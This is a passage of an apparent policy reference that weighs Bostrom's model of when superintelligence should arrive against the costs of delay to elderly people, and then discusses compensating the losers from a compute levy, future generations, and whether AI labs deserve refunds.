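Delaying superintelligence could matter most to people who are old or seriously ill. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, works out when superintelligence should arrive if only the interests of people alive today count. He compares building it to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise be fatal. About 170,000 people die every day, and a safe superintelligence might cure most of what kills them.

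His simplest model compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. People have 40 years left on average. If the launch goes well, medicine keeps everyone's risk of dying at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If it goes badly, everyone dies. The launch lengthens the average life if

(1 − risk) × 1,400 > 40

so any risk below about 97 percent is worth taking. The result depends heavily on the 1,400 years. If success extended life expectancy from 40 years to only 60, the limit would be 33 percent.

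A more realistic choice is between launching now and launching later, when safety research has lowered the risk. Each year of waiting makes the launch safer, but some people die before it happens. If m₀ is a person's yearly rate of dying before the launch, m₁ the rate after it, p the initial risk and r the rate at which research reduces that risk, the best delay in years is

(1/r) × ln[p(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)]

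or zero if this is negative. The table applies Bostrom's formula to people of different ages, assuming that the risk falls by 10 percent a year. The calculations are this reference's own. If the launch happens now at a risk of 20 percent, everyone has an 80 percent chance of living to see it succeed.

| Years left without superintelligence | Chance of seeing a successful launch after a one-year delay (20% initial risk) | Best delay, 20% initial risk | Best delay, 50% initial risk |
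|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 81% | 4 years | 13 years |
| 40 | 80% | 8 months | 9 years |
| 10 | 74% | None | 4 months |

A year's delay lowers the danger from AI by 2 percentage points, but an elderly woman in the bottom row has a 9.5 percent chance of dying during that year. The delay would have to cut the danger from 20 percent to about 11.6 percent to keep her chance of seeing a successful launch the same.

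She loses from a delay even if superintelligence helps her much less than Bostrom assumes. Suppose a successful launch would give her 30 more years instead of 10. She can expect 24 years if the launch happens now and 23.2 if it happens in a year, so the delay shortens her expected life by about nine and a half months.

In a more dangerous race, she would want the delay. Under Gan's high-danger assumptions, the common rule lengthens the takeoff from 18 to 69 months but cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 6 percent. Her chance of surviving the takeoff rises from 22 to 53 percent, even though she has a large chance of dying of something else first. Under the lower-danger assumptions, her chance of survival stays at about 64 or 65 percent. Old age alone therefore doesn't make someone worse off under the levy.

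Which stage to slow down also matters in Bostrom's fuller model. He expects safety research to go fastest just after the first system capable of superintelligence exists, when researchers can study the system itself. He therefore advises moving quickly until then and pausing briefly before full deployment. A training levy does roughly the opposite, since it slows development up to that point and does little to delay deployment. Early delay is more valuable in Gan's model than in Bostrom's, because Gan assumes AI systems are already dangerous during development, whereas Bostrom assumes AI can kill everyone only at launch. If Gan is closer to the truth, a training levy slows the right stage.

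Bostrom says the analysis in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* doesn't by itself support any particular policy. He notes that people who discount the future or dislike gambling with their lives should usually wait longer. A note at the start of the forum version adds that other important factors would affect which timeline is best overall.

Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead!*, objects that Bostrom's analysis puts expected wellbeing ahead of what people want. He doubts that the average person would accept even a 1 percent chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 in return for living to 1,000. If he is right, many elderly people would support a delay that Bostrom's formula counts as a loss for them, some for the sake of their grandchildren. Bostrom anticipates the point about grandchildren and replies that younger people also care about their parents and grandparents, so such concerns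 may roughly cancel out.

### Money and death

The government would need to pay the elderly woman about $200,000 to compensate her for the nine and a half months she would lose. This assumes that a life is worth $10 million and the average person has 40 years left, which makes a year worth $250,000. For every million people in her position, compensation would cost $200 billion, two and a half times what the five leading labs spend on research and training in a year. If a successful launch would instead give her 1,400 years, a year's delay would reduce her life expectancy by 80 years, and each person in her position would need $20 million.

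Even if the treasury could afford this, it would be paying her for a risk, and the money would not make up for her death if she died during the delay. Broome (1978) explains why in *Trying to value a life*. Economists measure a loss by the smallest payment the loser would accept for it. Leaving bequests aside, no finite sum is enough for someone who is about to die, because she can't use it. Broome's claim is that money is the wrong measure of a life's value, not that the value is infinite.

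The usual way round this is to pay people for the risk of death before anyone knows who will die. The price is then finite, but *How to value a person's life* points out that it rises faster than the risk, because the more likely a person is to die, the less likely she is to spend the money. Suppose she values her life at $10 million and values money only while she is alive. By this reference's calculation, she would accept about $100,000 for a 1 percent risk, $1.1 million for 10 percent and $90 million for 90 percent.

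Broome thinks pricing the chance this way takes advantage of people's ignorance. In one of his examples, a computer has put the names of the people a project would kill in a sealed box. The project fails if an official opens the box, because the people named would refuse any offer, but it goes ahead if the box stays shut, because everyone accepts a small payment. The project would kill the same people in both cases. He also imagines a risk of one in ten million, which people might ignore. A country of fifty million could then approve a project expected to kill five people and record the cost of those deaths as zero.

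A policy can be judged ex ante, by people's chances beforehand, or ex post, by what happens to each person. A compute levy might leave the public no worse off ex ante, but it can't realistically do so ex post. About ten million people die worldwide every two months. If the levy delayed superintelligence by two months, and AI would have been safe anyway, some of the people who died in that time would have lived longer without the levy, and nobody could identify or compensate them.

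Going without a levy can fail the ex post test too, because a catastrophe could kill people who would have survived under a levy, and no refund could reach them either. So the test can't settle which policy is better, and a promise that nobody will be worse off has to be about chances. Even then, the elderly woman loses if her chances get worse. She may also disagree with the government about what her chances are, just as labs and regulators do.

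### People who don't exist yet

Future generations have the most to gain from the levy. A year's delay would harm them very little, while extinction would prevent them from existing. Bostrom argued in 2003 that very long delays can be worthwhile if they lower the risk of extinction and everyone who might ever live counts equally. The 2026 paper leaves future people out. Its measure of risk can also stand for the expected share of people killed, so a 20 percent chance of killing everyone counts the same as the certain death of a fifth of humanity. People alive now face the same odds of dying in either case, but the second is far better for people who might be born later, because survivors can have children.

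The Pareto standard has no good way to count effects on future people. A levy that changed the course of AI would change who meets whom and when they have children, so after a few generations different people would exist. Someone who exists only under the levy isn't, in the usual sense, better or worse off than she would have been without it. Counting future people strengthens the case that the levy does more good than harm, but it doesn't help show that nobody loses.

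A government can borrow to help compensate people today and leave later taxpayers to repay the debt. If the levy prevents extinction, those taxpayers will be better off even after repaying it.

### Whether polluters should get compensation

Many people would object to protecting labs from losses. If a factory has to stop poisoning a river, its neighbours don't usually owe it compensation for lost profit. Measuring losses from a baseline with no tax, as this argument does, treats labs as if they had a right to endanger everyone else.

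In the example of three identical labs, the best level of compute is 3 units per lab, whether the labs or the public hold the right. If the labs have a right to be no worse off than they were, each must keep its original $19.25 billion, and the public loses $30.75 billion. If the public has a right to be safe, the labs must pay it for the danger that remains, which leaves each lab with $9 billion and the public breaking even. The total is $27 billion in both cases, so efficiency is no basis for choosing between them.

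Faivre and Cen suggest directing the tax revenue to the people AI harms, because those who cause the harms are generally not those who suffer them. Compensating companies may also set a bad precedent. If they learn that governments will pay them to give up a dangerous activity, they have a reason to start another.

In the labs' defence, they have broken no law, and their investors invested under the existing rules. A fixed refund also preserves the incentive to cut compute, so the public gets the same safety whether or not the labs get the refund.

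The best argument for compensation is political. A levy would cost a handful of companies billions of dollars each, giving them strong reason to oppose it, while the benefit to each voter would be small and hard to see. In the example, a $4 billion levy with full refunds gives the public $18 billion, which it would forgo if a levy without full refunds were proposed instead and failed to pass. The public may even gain by paying the companies more than a full refund.

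The evidence that labs must be compensated before they accept a tax is mixed. Faivre and Cen report that Virginia's lawmakers approved what appears to be the first American tax tied directly to data centres' electricity use. Jackson and Kanik quote Dario Amodei, whose company would have to pay a compute levy, as saying in 2025 that the response to AI will "involve taxes on people like me". Compensation also doesn't guarantee that a tax will last. The Dutch government gave companies free allowances for nearly all their emissions and still plans to scrap its carbon levy.

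### A veto for every loser

Applied strictly, the standard lets any one person block the levy, including the elderly woman or a chipmaker's shareholder. Training would then continue as before, although nobody had asked the rest of the world to agree to that. If the baseline were a world in which no one had started the race, a person who feared extinction could use the same rule to block the race itself. The outcome therefore depends on the baseline, which in practice is whatever companies are already doing.

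The veto has some merit because it stops a majority from sacrificing a few people for a modest gain, and it forces the government to find out who loses and by how much. A weaker rule might have let officials overlook the elderly woman.

Broome offers a way to keep the standard without giving every loser a veto. If everyone gains after compensation, that is a good reason to go ahead. If someone loses, the test doesn't settle whether to go ahead, and the government has to weigh the losses against the gains in some other way. He sees no reason to think that the winners could fully compensate the losers in every good project.

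Haggstrom thinks that requiring everyone on Earth to consent to superintelligence would amount to a blanket prohibition, which he suggests may be going too far. He instead asks that a solid majority of the world's population consent before anyone builds it. A levy could reasonably start with less support, because a legislature can repeal a tax that turns out to be a mistake, though repeal wouldn't help people who had already died waiting for the technology's benefits.
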